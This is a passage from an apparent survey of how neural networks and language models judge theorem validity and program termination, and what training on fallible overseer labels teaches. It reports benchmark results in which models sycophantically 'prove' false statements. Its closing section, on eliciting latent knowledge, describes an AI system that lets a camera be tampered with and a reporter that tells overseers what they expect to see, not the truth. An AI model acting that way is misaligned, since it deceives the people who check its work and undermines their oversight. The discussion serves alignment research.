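A cleverer program could handle that case, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no program handles every case. Such a program would solve the halting problem, because we can translate any program into a statement that is valid exactly if the program halts. Their result also implies that no computable function of a valid statement's length limits the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a program could check every proof up to that limit and output "invalid" if none worked.

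This also affects training labels. A proof certifies that a statement is valid, but there may be no certificate that a statement is invalid, and an unproved statement may still be a theorem. Researchers who trained early classifiers therefore used substitutes for non-theorems.

### Early classifiers

*HolStep* (Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy, 2017) collected over 2 million steps from 11,400 computer-checked proofs. Half of the steps were needed in the final proofs. People or automated searches had derived the other half along the way, but the final proofs didn't use them. Networks had to predict which steps were useful. The labels don't distinguish true statements from false ones, because the unneeded steps were also correctly derived.

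Whether a step is useful depends on the conjecture being proved, so Kaliszyk and colleagues tested each type of network with and without the conjecture in its input. Wang, Tang and colleagues later did the same with FormulaNet, which represents each statement as a graph, in *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding* (2017). The table gives the best accuracy for each type of network. Guessing would score 50%.

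| Network | Without the conjecture (%) | With the conjecture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 71 | 71 |
| Convolutional network | 83 | 82 |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 83 | 83 |
| FormulaNet | 90.0 | 90.3 |

Logistic regression reached 71% accuracy using only the symbols or characters in a step. Adding the conjecture to the input made almost no difference to any network's accuracy, so the networks had learned what useful steps generally look like, not how a step helps prove a given conjecture. Kaliszyk and colleagues concluded that their networks matched short patterns of symbols and did no logical reasoning.

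The dataset partly explains why seeing the conjecture hardly helped FormulaNet. Wang and colleagues found that only 0.8% of the training statements were useful for one conjecture and useless for another. A predictor that never saw the conjecture could therefore reach 97% accuracy in principle, and training did little to make a network compare the statement with the conjecture. But FormulaNet's accuracy was still well below 97%, so the conjecture could have helped it correct many of its errors.

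Other tests by Wang and colleagues show which features the networks used. FormulaNet scored 81.5% when given only the names of the symbols in each statement, not their arrangement. A version that kept the original variable names scored 89.7%, but its score fell to 82.3% when the researchers shuffled those names, which doesn't change what a statement means. FormulaNet avoids this weakness by replacing all variable names with the same label.

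Holophrasm, an automated prover, contains a network that estimates whether a statement is provable from given hypotheses. The prover uses this estimate to decide which line of proof to explore. Whalen (2016) reported in *Holophrasm* that the network was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 62.1% for always answering "not provable".

The network's positive examples were steps from known proofs. Its negative examples were steps that Holophrasm's other networks suggested and that matched none of the positive examples. Nobody had shown that these suggestions were unprovable, and some may have been theorems. The 77.6% therefore measures how well the network distinguishes steps in known proofs from the other networks' suggestions. An error only wastes search time, because Holophrasm doesn't accept a theorem until it has built a complete proof. It found proofs for 14.3% of its test theorems.

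### False statements that look like theorems

To test language models on statements known to be false, *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) started with more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. A language model, given each problem and its solution, changed the problem into a plausible but false statement. For example, one original problem was to find all functions that satisfy a certain equation, and the altered version was to prove that a nonzero function satisfies it. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medalist then improved the wording and discarded changes that were meaningless or too easy to spot, which left 504 problems.

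Petrov and colleagues asked ten models to prove the false statements and sorted the responses into four categories:

- Ideal: the model disproves the statement and recovers the original theorem.
- Corrected: it recovers the original theorem but does not disprove the false one.
- Detected: it recognizes that the statement is false but does not recover the original.
- Sycophantic: it misses the error and offers a proof of the false statement.

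A language model sorted the responses and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250. The table orders the models by the share of the original problems they solved and gives each model's share of sycophantic responses to the false versions.

| Model | Solved the original problem (%) | "Proved" the false statement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 51.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.4 | 70.2 |
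| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.4 | 33.7 |
| Grok 4 | 46.8 | 43.4 |
| o4-mini | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5 | 55.6 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 32.3 | 56.3 |

Models that solved more problems tended to "prove" fewer false statements, but DeepSeek-V3.1 solved about as many problems as Gemini 2.5 Pro and "proved" false statements nearly twice as often.

MathArena, a platform that regularly tests new models on mathematics, has a similar test, described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). MathArena's researchers took 87 claims from the abstracts of research papers posted between February and April 2026 and altered them, for instance by reversing an implication, so that the new claims are false if the papers are right. A model fails if it claims to prove the altered statement, and succeeds if it calls the statement false or says that it cannot prove it. The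 next table compares failures on this test with correct answers to a separate set of research questions.

| Model | Claimed to prove the false statement (%) | Answered research questions correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.3 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 85.8 | 59.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.3 | 56.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 90.8 | 45.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.5 | 58.0 |

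These results date from about May 2026, and all these models now have successors. GPT-5.5 was only 7 percentage points better than GPT-5.4 at answering research questions, but it failed less than half as often on false statements. Rejecting false statements therefore seems to be partly separate from mathematical ability.

A model that refused to prove anything would pass both tests. Petrov and colleagues' results on the original problems rule this out for the models they tested. MathArena's research questions require an answer such as a number or formula instead of a proof, so they don't show how often a model would refuse to prove a true statement.

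### Plausible form and the presumption of truth

If a model can't tell whether a statement is true, it may rely on how the statement looks. The altered statements look like theorems because each differs only slightly from a real one. A request for a proof also suggests that the statement is true, since proof problems in textbooks and competitions rarely involve false statements.

When Petrov and colleagues told models to check a statement before proving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of sycophantic responses fell by 34 percentage points, to about 36%. The model must therefore have been able to notice many of the errors it had missed without this instruction. Most of the improvement across models came from "corrected" responses, in which the model proved a repaired statement, often without mentioning the error.

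The presumption can arise without the user's authority. In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues made it appear that the model itself had proposed the false theorem earlier in the conversation, and the rate of sycophantic responses rose by up to 15.6 percentage points.

On problems that asked for a proof, GPT-5 was also more likely to "prove" the false statement when it had failed to solve the original problem (47.7%) than when it had solved it (21.5%). This fits the idea that models go by how a statement looks, and presume it is true, when they can't work out whether it is. But the errors in hard problems may also be harder to spot, and GPT-5 sometimes "proved" the false statement even when it could prove the original theorem.

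Results from a more neutral request support the same conclusion. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked newer GPT models to prove or refute each of 200 conjectures randomly sampled from recent papers. The models offered 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, so they did not simply assume that a published conjecture was true. A second instance of the same model accepted 84% of these results, but no experts checked them. Some counterexamples exploited careless wording, such as a graph with a single point that the conjecture was probably meant to exclude.

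### Requiring a checked proof

A system that must produce a proof in a language such as Lean gets no credit for a merely plausible argument. It may fail to find a proof, but it cannot prove a false statement unless the checker has a flaw. Similarly, a SAT solver can give checkable evidence for its answer, while a network that only predicts satisfiability cannot.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models in this way on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. The models had to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. With up to $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 settled 44%. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians, and some of the Lean versions may not match exactly what the proposers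 intended.

The share of conjectures settled rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no sign of leveling off. A failed attempt is therefore little evidence about whether a conjecture is true, since a longer search might succeed. Some searches might never succeed, however long they run, because, as Adamczewski notes, Lean's axioms could leave a conjecture undecided, with no proof of either it or its negation.

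Models found it much harder to write proofs in Lean than to give answers alone. In MathArena's tests, GPT-5.5 answered 74.1% of research questions correctly but proved only 17.1% of a separate set of 41 research statements in Lean. *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that a single such proof might need thousands of lines.

The best-known example of what such systems can achieve is the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. If it were false, a long enough computation would find a zero off the line, but checking zeros one by one could never prove it, because there are infinitely many. Alpöge's proof of the generalized hypothesis, found with Claude, includes this case and is 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no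 version for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The day after its release in November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof after confirming four things:

- The hypothesis is stated correctly in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
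- The theorem it proves is exactly the one stated in Mathlib, according to two independent tools.
- The proof is valid according to Lean's own checker and several others. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

People can know that the argument is correct without understanding it. They still have to check that the formal statement matches what they mean, which is why the first of these checks matters.

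A true statement can also have a faulty proof. On the day that Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted someone else's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Even a perfect predictor of whether statements are true would not have found these problems, because the hypothesis is true.

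### Confidence before and after a proof

Language models can also give confidence estimates. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them for up to three weeks. The researchers removed 13, mainly because someone had already solved them or because the statement was unclear.

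The model's stated probabilities for the other 87 conjectures averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it settled only nine (10.3%). The probabilities were still useful for ranking. In random pairs of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher probability 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The standard error is about 10 percentage points because there were only nine successes. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70.

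Khaitan and colleagues found that high confidence often came from a promising simplification of the problem that did not lead to a full proof. The model also solved two problems only because the researchers' wording left out conditions. Lean accepted both solutions, but the researchers did not count them as successes.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026) measured confidence later, after models had written a proof but before a verifier had checked it. On 398 problems in theoretical computer science, the verifier accepted 15.6% of the proofs that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote at one of its higher settings, and the model's stated confidence typically differed from the acceptance rate by 4.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 had a smaller error of about 2 points, but the verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs. A model that always gave a low probability would do equally well, even if it could not tell which of its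 proofs were correct.

Both studies measured a model's confidence that it could prove something, or had done so. This differs from confidence that a conjecture is true, since a model could be sure that a conjecture is true but unable to prove it. Researchers could test the second kind of confidence by asking a model for the probability that each conjecture in a set such as Adamczewski's is true, then comparing the answers with later proofs and refutations. The comparison would cover only conjectures that someone had settled, and a model that was well calibrated on those might not be on the rest.

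## What do networks learn about whether programs terminate?

Some mathematical conjectures are equivalent to saying that a certain program never stops. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upward and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Turing's theorem rules out a tester that can tell whether any given program stops, since a program could run the tester on itself and do the opposite of the tester's answer.

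If a tester answers "I don't know" on some program, a programmer can add the right answer for that program as a special case. Turing's argument then produces a different program on which the improved tester fails. As Valmari (2013) points out in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, every tester therefore fails on infinitely many programs, though each of those programs can be answered correctly by some other tester.

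In software verification, the question is usually whether a program stops on every possible input. *CWM* (Copet, Carbonneaux et al., 2025) notes that running the program can hardly show that it does, because there are too many inputs to try, or that it doesn't, because nobody can watch a run go on forever.

### Why guessing often works

Turing's theorem doesn't limit how often a tester can be right. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) proves that, for one standard kind of Turing machine, a fast algorithm gives the right answer for almost every machine. These machines have n states and a head that reads and writes 0s and 1s on a tape with a left end and no right end. If the head moves left from the first cell, it falls off and the computation ends without officially halting.

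In a large machine chosen at random, each of the first few steps almost certainly leads to a state the machine has not used before. The instructions for a new state are equally likely to move the head left or right, so the head follows a random walk. Half of all machines fall off the tape at the first step, and a random walk that starts at the edge eventually falls off with probability 1. As the number of states n grows, the share of machines that fall off before repeating a state approaches 100%. An algorithm can recognize these machines by running each one for at most n steps.

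A tester that always answered "does not halt" would therefore be right about almost every large machine. Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result" and gives another example, a version of C++ in which a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Programmers could still write any program in this language, but almost every random program would halt for a trivial reason.

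Other models give less encouraging results. If the tape is infinite in both directions, the head cannot fall off, and Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, described that case as open. About 13.5% of large machines are easy to decide in any of these models because none of their instructions leads to the halt state. Valmari also considered languages in which a program can end with a block of arbitrary data. For each such language, every tester that never gives a wrong answer must answer "I don't know" on at least a fixed positive share of programs once they are long enough, and that share is the same for every tester.

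In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay prove that if an N-bit program is still running after roughly 2^(2N) steps, it can stop only at exceptional times, which make up a vanishing share of all later times. This is because a program that halts is a description of its own running time, so a short program's running time always has a short description, and most large numbers have no short description.

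This doesn't show that such a program will probably run forever, since it could stop at one of the exceptional times. Calude and Stay had to assume a computable probability distribution over running times to get a probability, and any such distribution makes very long times rare. The threshold is also far too large to reach in practice. On one machine, the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture has 3,484 bits, so an observer would have to wait for more than 2^6,968 steps.

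Very small programs that halt can do so much sooner. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002) ran every program of up to 84 bits on one simple universal machine for up to 100 instructions, and proved that all those still running would never halt.

These results concern random programs, which look nothing like the ones people write. But programmers often use a similar rule, and assume a program is stuck if it has run much longer than expected.

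### A classifier trained on timeouts

Alon and David (2022) used this rule to label training data in *Using Graph Neural Networks for Program Termination*. They generated 950 short C programs and ran each one on many inputs. If any run reached a time limit, they labeled the program "non-terminating", which creates the timeout bias described earlier. A program that runs forever only on rare inputs could also be mislabeled "terminating" if none of those inputs came up.

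The network was a message-passing network on a program's syntax tree, which shows how its statements and expressions nest. It had four message-passing layers, so each node received information from at most four steps away. The network then averaged the vectors of all nodes, and a few more layers turned the average into a prediction. This kind of network can detect local patterns, such as a loop that never changes the variables in its condition, but it cannot track the variables' values through a long run.

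Alon and David tested the network on 249 programs from a 2022 software-verification competition, whose labels did not come from their timeouts. They measured how often it ranked a random terminating program as more likely to terminate than a random non-terminating one. Guessing would score 0.5, regardless of how many of the programs terminated. A version that gave every neighbor a fixed weight scored 0.88, and one that learned how much attention to give each neighbor scored 0.93. The networks had therefore learned something from generated programs that also applied to programs written by people.

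The attention weights give some idea of what the network learned. In one example program with three loops, the first keeps setting a to 2 as long as a is greater than b, so it can run forever if b is less than 2. The network gave the most attention to the links between loops and their conditions. The infinite loop's link had the highest weight of the three, but Alon and David found the differences too unreliable to identify the loop at fault. Loop conditions are useful for almost any way of predicting termination, from real analysis to crude pattern matching, so attention to them doesn't show which one the network used.

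Alon and David trained a separate network on 180 generated programs to locate the fault by marking the outermost infinite loop. On 50 new programs, the average overlap between the marked and correct parts of the tree was above 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The labels for this task also came from timeouts.

### Language models on a verification benchmark

Sultan and colleagues tested language models on a much larger set, the 2,328 C programs from the termination category of the 2025 competition. For each program, a model could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". If it answered "does not terminate", it also had to provide a witness. This is a graph of program states and the steps between them, with a cycle that the program can follow forever. The verification tool UAutomizer then checked whether the program could actually do so.

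The competition's scoring rule penalizes wrong answers heavily.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | 2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", valid witness | 1 |
| Correct "does not terminate", invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

Always answering "terminates" would lose nearly 10 points per program on average, even though most of the programs terminate. That answer gains points on average only if its chance of being right is above 32/34, or about 94%. The threshold for "does not terminate" is the same if the witness is certain to be valid, and higher otherwise. A correct "terminates" earns the most points and requires no proof.

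Each model answered 20 times per program. One score uses a single answer chosen at random, and the other uses ten answers and counts the result as "unknown" unless they agree. The competition's total score weights its four categories of program equally and has a maximum of 4,079.

| System | Score, one answer | Score, ten agreeing answers | Valid witnesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON (tool) | 3,685 | – | – |
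| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7 |
| UAutomizer (tool) | 3,334 | – | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8 |
| AProVE (tool) | 2,219 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3 |

The last column gives the share of correct "does not terminate" answers that came with a valid witness. With ten answers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat every tool except PROTON, which won the category that year. GPT-4o, the only model that did not reason at length before answering, did far worse than the others.

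The ranking is only approximate. The tools had 15 minutes of processor time per program, while the models ran on different hardware and answered up to ten times. The models' scores may also be too low, because the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers approves it, but Sultan and colleagues used only one. Both leading models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

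The large gain from requiring agreement shows that the weaker models' errors were often inconsistent. Qwen3-32B, whose ten answers disagreed on 23% of programs, gained 2,670 points. GPT-5, whose answers disagreed on 3%, gained only 309.

### Length, threads and names

All the models scored lower on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 correctly labeled "terminates" averaged about 4,400 tokens (words or word fragments), while those it wrongly labeled "terminates" averaged 13,500. Longer programs also tend to have more variables and more complicated control flow, so length may not be the cause.

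GPT-5 had particular trouble with concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once and their steps can interleave in many ways. It failed on 15% of one group of these programs, mostly by answering "does not terminate" for programs that do terminate. It made almost no errors on programs that tested ordinary loops, arrays or recursion.

A model might also rely on names, since a variable called "forever" suggests an infinite loop. Sultan and colleagues tested this by replacing function and variable names with neutral ones, and found no drop in performance. They used a smaller set of 115 terminating and 115 non-terminating Python programs, which Copet and colleagues had translated from competition programs. The result therefore doesn't show that names were unimportant in the longer C programs.

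### Shallow recognition or an awkward format?

GPT-5 was nearly always right about whether a program terminates, but more than half of its witnesses failed. It may recognize programs that look as if they run forever without working out how, or it may work this out but make mistakes when writing the answer as a graph.

The graphs failed because they described something the program could not do. Formatting errors alone don't explain the failures, since GPT-5's graphs always had the right structure and only about 5% of Claude's had the wrong one.

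Sultan and colleagues tested a simpler format by asking models for a logical condition that describes exactly which inputs make a program run forever. They used 40 short non-terminating programs with at most two input variables. One of them starts with a whole number i and repeats one step as long as i is negative: it adds 1 to i unless i is −5. From −10, the program counts up to −5 and gets stuck there. From −3, it reaches 0 and stops. The correct condition is therefore i ≤ −5.

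CWM gave this condition and explained it soundly, but in one attempt it drew the wrong graph for the same program. The graph's cycle included the instruction that adds 1, which the program cannot repeat forever. For another program, CWM drew a valid graph but gave the wrong condition, i = 0, although every starting value from −5 to 5 leads to an infinite loop.

The next table gives the share of attempts that were correct in each format.

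| Model | Condition (%) | Graph (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 80 |
| CWM | 82 | 75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85 | 77 |

The graph format is somewhat awkward, since it lowered success by 7 or 8 percentage points. But Claude produced valid graphs for 80% of these short programs, compared with 41% of its correct "does not terminate" answers on the whole benchmark, a much larger difference. GPT-5's results also suggest that program length matters, because the non-terminating programs for which its witness failed were about twice as long as those for which it succeeded.

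Shallow recognition does not explain success on short programs well, because a model that only noticed something suspicious would rarely find the exact set of inputs that keep a program from terminating. Claude still succeeded in 77% of attempts on 40 further programs whose conditions involved products or squares. Its errors on these programs usually came from ignoring a check before the loop or finding only some of the inputs.

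The evidence on long programs is weaker. A model might correctly identify why a long program runs forever and still get one of the many steps in the graph wrong. It might also have given the right answer for a poor reason. Asking for conditions on long programs would help distinguish these possibilities, but Sultan and colleagues did this only for short ones.

The benchmark also contains only programs for which somebody knows the answer, so the models' accuracy may not carry over to other programs. Sultan and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection helps explain why language models come close to the best tools on termination, which is undecidable, but not on SAT. Researchers often generate SAT problems to be hard, whereas people who work on verification contributed the programs in the termination benchmark, and many of these resemble ordinary code.

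Sultan and colleagues left systematic tests of robustness to future work. These would involve rewriting each program without changing what it does, or making a small change that reverses whether it terminates. Results on a related task, predicting a program's output, suggest that such tests are needed. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), models were generally a little less accurate after researchers changed the input or rewrote the program without changing its meaning, but GPT-5.2's accuracy fell substantially.

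### Guessing a proof instead of an answer

A model can also propose a reason why a program terminates, for a checker to verify. The reason is usually a ranking function, which calculates a whole number from the program's variables. This number must fall at every step of the loop and never be negative while the loop is running. A whole number can fall only a limited number of times before it becomes negative, so the loop must stop.

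For every deterministic program that terminates, the number of steps left is a ranking function. But no algorithm can find and confirm a ranking function for every such program, since that would solve the halting problem.

*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that is harder than it looks. While x is greater than 0, the program repeatedly subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. If y starts negative, x grows at first. The table traces the program from x = 5 and y = −2, ignoring C's limits on the size of numbers.

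| Step | x | y | −y | (y − 1)² + 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −2 | 2 | 19 |
| 1 | 7 | −1 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | −2 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | −3 | 14 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | −4 | 13 |
| 7 | −2 | 5 | −5 | 12 |

No quantity of the form ax + by + c works. Each step lowers it by ay − b. If a is not zero, ay − b is negative for some values of y, so the quantity sometimes rises. If a is zero, the quantity must fall as y grows, and it eventually becomes negative while x is still large.

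One solution uses two quantities in turn. While y is 0 or less, −y is nonnegative and falls by 1 at each step. Once y is positive, x falls at every step until the loop stops. The pair (−y, x) is called a two-phase ranking function.

The last column of the table shows that a single quantity can also work if it includes a square. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) uses a mirror image of this program as an example. In the notation used here, the paper's quantity is (y − 1)² + 2x. After one step it becomes y² + 2(x − y), a decrease of exactly 1.

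Li and colleagues built a system called RAINFALL, in which a language model fills in blanks in the program's code. The added code records the proposed quantities before and after each step and states what must be true of them. UAutomizer then tries to prove these statements for all inputs. The researchers use the example to illustrate three kinds of wrong guess and how RAINFALL catches them:

- The model changes the program so that it subtracts 1 from x instead of y, which makes x alone a valid ranking function. RAINFALL compares the code with the original and rejects it.
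- The model proposes (−y, x) but leaves out the statement that x must fall in the second phase. Some programs that never stop would pass this weaker test, so RAINFALL rejects it as incomplete.
- The model proposes (−y, x − 2). UAutomizer finds the counterexample x = 1 and y = 1, where both quantities are already negative but the loop still has a step to run.

RAINFALL sends the counterexample back to the model, which then proposes (−y, x), and UAutomizer accepts it.

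### What guess-and-check systems have proved

This method predates its use with language models. *Neural Termination Analysis* (2021) trained a small network for each program on records of the program's runs, until the network's output behaved like a ranking function on those runs. A solver then checked whether the network was a valid ranking function for every possible run.

Li and colleagues tested RAINFALL on 358 C programs that are known to terminate, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the language model.

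| System | Programs proved to terminate |
|---|---|
| RAINFALL | 333 |
| LOOPY (language model with a checker) | 314 |
| PROTON 2.1 | 311 |
| UAutomizer | 283 |
| AProVE | 282 |

RAINFALL proved 302 of the programs with its first guess and 31 more after feedback. Together, RAINFALL and PROTON 2.1 proved 346. On a subset of 170 programs, RAINFALL proved 163 with GPT-5.5 as its language model and 138 with Qwen-Plus.

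These figures count proofs of termination, which is a different measure from accuracy on the competition's benchmark. All 358 programs terminate, so a model that always answered "terminates" would be 100% accurate without proving anything. RAINFALL gets no credit when it fails to find a proof and reports "unknown". It handles only programs with a single loop, and it cannot prove that a program runs forever.

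A correct guess can fail the check because the checker runs out of time. On the subset of 170 programs, RAINFALL with DeepSeek failed on nine. For five of these, the proposed functions involved loops with remainders or multiplication, and UAutomizer did not finish within 60 seconds. With a limit of 600 seconds, it confirmed three of the five.

A system called LIFT has a model guess an upper limit on how many times a loop can run. The limit doesn't have to be tight, so the model has more room for error than with an exact ranking function. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* (2026) reports that LIFT proved termination for 152 of 171 programs. When Li and colleagues ran LIFT themselves with DeepSeek, it succeeded on 140 of 170.

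Most of these programs are public, so a model may have seen them or their solutions during training. A checker guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that the model worked it out. To reduce this problem, Medley and Manolios made new test functions by combining existing ones. The simplest combination joins two functions with a switch that determines which one runs. If each function has a ranking function, the sum of those ranking functions is a ranking function for the combination.

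The open model gpt-oss-120b could solve some difficult functions individually. One of them repeatedly triples a and doubles b as long as a is positive and less than b. The ratio of b to a shrinks by a third each time. In two of 20 attempts, the model found a working function, 3b/a rounded down. But it often failed on a combination of two functions that it could solve separately.

Medley and Manolios studied this on ten difficult combinations of functions. If the model could always split a combination into its two parts, its success rate on the combination should equal the product of its success rates on the parts. On seven of the ten, its success rate was no higher than this product. Explaining in the prompt how the functions had been combined made little difference.

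The best results came from dividing the work between the model and ACL2s, a theorem prover with its own termination analysis. ACL2s split each function into simple loops, the model proposed ranking functions for the loops that ACL2s could not handle, and ACL2s assembled the full proof. This solved 39% more problems than the model with feedback from the prover, and more than three times as many as ACL2s alone.

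## What does training teach when the overseer's labels may be wrong?

In the SAT and factoring experiments, the labels were correct but the targets were intractable. People who train AI systems on difficult work often face a different problem. An overseer, the person or system that supplies labels or rewards, can usually produce a label, for example by reading a long proof and deciding whether it looks sound. But that label may be wrong, even when the model could have given the right answer.

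Training on such labels can teach a model to predict the overseer's judgment instead of the truth. In experiments, models have often become more accurate than the labels they were trained on. But the gains vary widely between tasks and almost disappear when the overseer's mistakes are easy to predict.

### Unreachable answers and mistaken labels

As in the earlier experiments, training rewards any computation that predicts the labels well, and the data cannot favor either of two rules that agree on every training example. The SimpleLogic networks learned rules that failed on problems from another sampler. Similarly, a model could learn a rule that matches the truth only where the overseer's labels do.

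The limits on efficient learners apply less directly here. The regularity lemma holds for any target, and here the target is the overseer's judgment, so the lemma limits how well an efficient model can predict that judgment, not how much the model can work out about the truth. For example, a reviewer who approves every neatly written proof is easy to predict, even if the errors in those proofs are hard to find.

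If the overseer also labels the test set, the test score measures agreement with the overseer rather than correctness. A model that is always right then loses points wherever the overseer is wrong, as it would if researchers recorded a solver's timeouts as "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

If no feasible algorithm solves SAT, better labels will not make a network solve it. A mistaken label is less of an obstacle if the model can already work out the right answer, because the task is then to get the model to report it. Researchers call this elicitation. (Certificates and debate, which help an overseer check an answer, are another approach.)

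### Facts that training cannot check

Alignment researchers call a fact inaccessible if nobody can check it and training a model on checkable facts would not also teach it to report that fact. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. Anyone can compare its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may have to represent what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check a description of her thoughts in the same way. Similarly, people can more easily check whether an argument convinces them than whether it is correct.

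Training can still teach a model to predict some facts that nobody checks. For example, the simplest model that predicts tomorrow's weather might be a physical simulation that also predicts next month's. But a model of Alice's speech needs extra computation to turn its representation of her thoughts into a description, and training has to favor computation that describes them truthfully. A model that can predict how its answers will be scored could instead give whichever answer scores best.

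*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building in which an AI system protects a diamond. A network predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. To predict that video correctly, the network must take the tampering into account, so it has information that the video does not show.

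To get at this information, developers could add a second output, called a reporter, which uses the network's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train the reporter on simple scenes that people fully understand. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on those scenes:

- The direct translator converts the network's own representation of the scene into an answer.
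- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

The two reporters give the same answers on every training scene, so they have exactly the same loss. Their answers differ when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice. If the diamond is gone but the video still shows it, and the reporters are asked whether it is there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Christiano and colleagues write that it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find.

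A preference for simpler models does not always favor the direct translator. One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Suppose the network represents individual cells, while people see only large moving objects. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells in each object, while a human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave. As the patterns get larger, the direct translator can become more complicated than the human simulator.

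These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a situation in which it would fail. A counterexample shows that a method can fail, not that it usually will. The Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, gives one such exchange in *ELK prize results*. The proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the network's internal state. The counterexample was a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers and describes a randomly chosen scene consistent with the video. Its answers vary, but they reveal nothing that a person could not have inferred.

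### When 5% of the labels are wrong

The two reporters have the same loss only if every label is correct. Suppose an overseer labels 10,000 proofs as valid or invalid. The overseer labels 500 proofs as valid even though each contains a well-hidden error, and labels the other 9,500 correctly. The table compares a model that predicts whether each proof is valid with one that predicts the overseer's label. The loss is the negative-logarithm penalty used earlier, and each model is equally confident in every answer it gives.

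| What the model predicts | Agreement with labels (%) | True accuracy (%) | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 95 | 100 | 0.199 |
| The overseer's label | 100 | 95 | 0 |

Training therefore favors the less accurate model, which also scores higher on any test set the same overseer labels. It would be wrong about every proof with a hidden error. It may also be easier to learn, since it doesn't have to find those errors.

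The result changes if the overseer's mistakes are random and unrelated to the proofs. No model can then predict which labels are wrong, so none can expect to agree with more than 95% of new labels, and the truthful model reaches that limit. Imitating the overseer has an advantage only if the model can predict the overseer's mistakes.

An overseer might also guess on the hardest tenth of the proofs and be right half the time, which again makes 5% of all labels wrong. A truthful model would match the labels on those proofs no more often than random guessing would, so those labels give no reason to prefer a truthful model. The model's behavior on hard proofs has to come from what it learned on the others.

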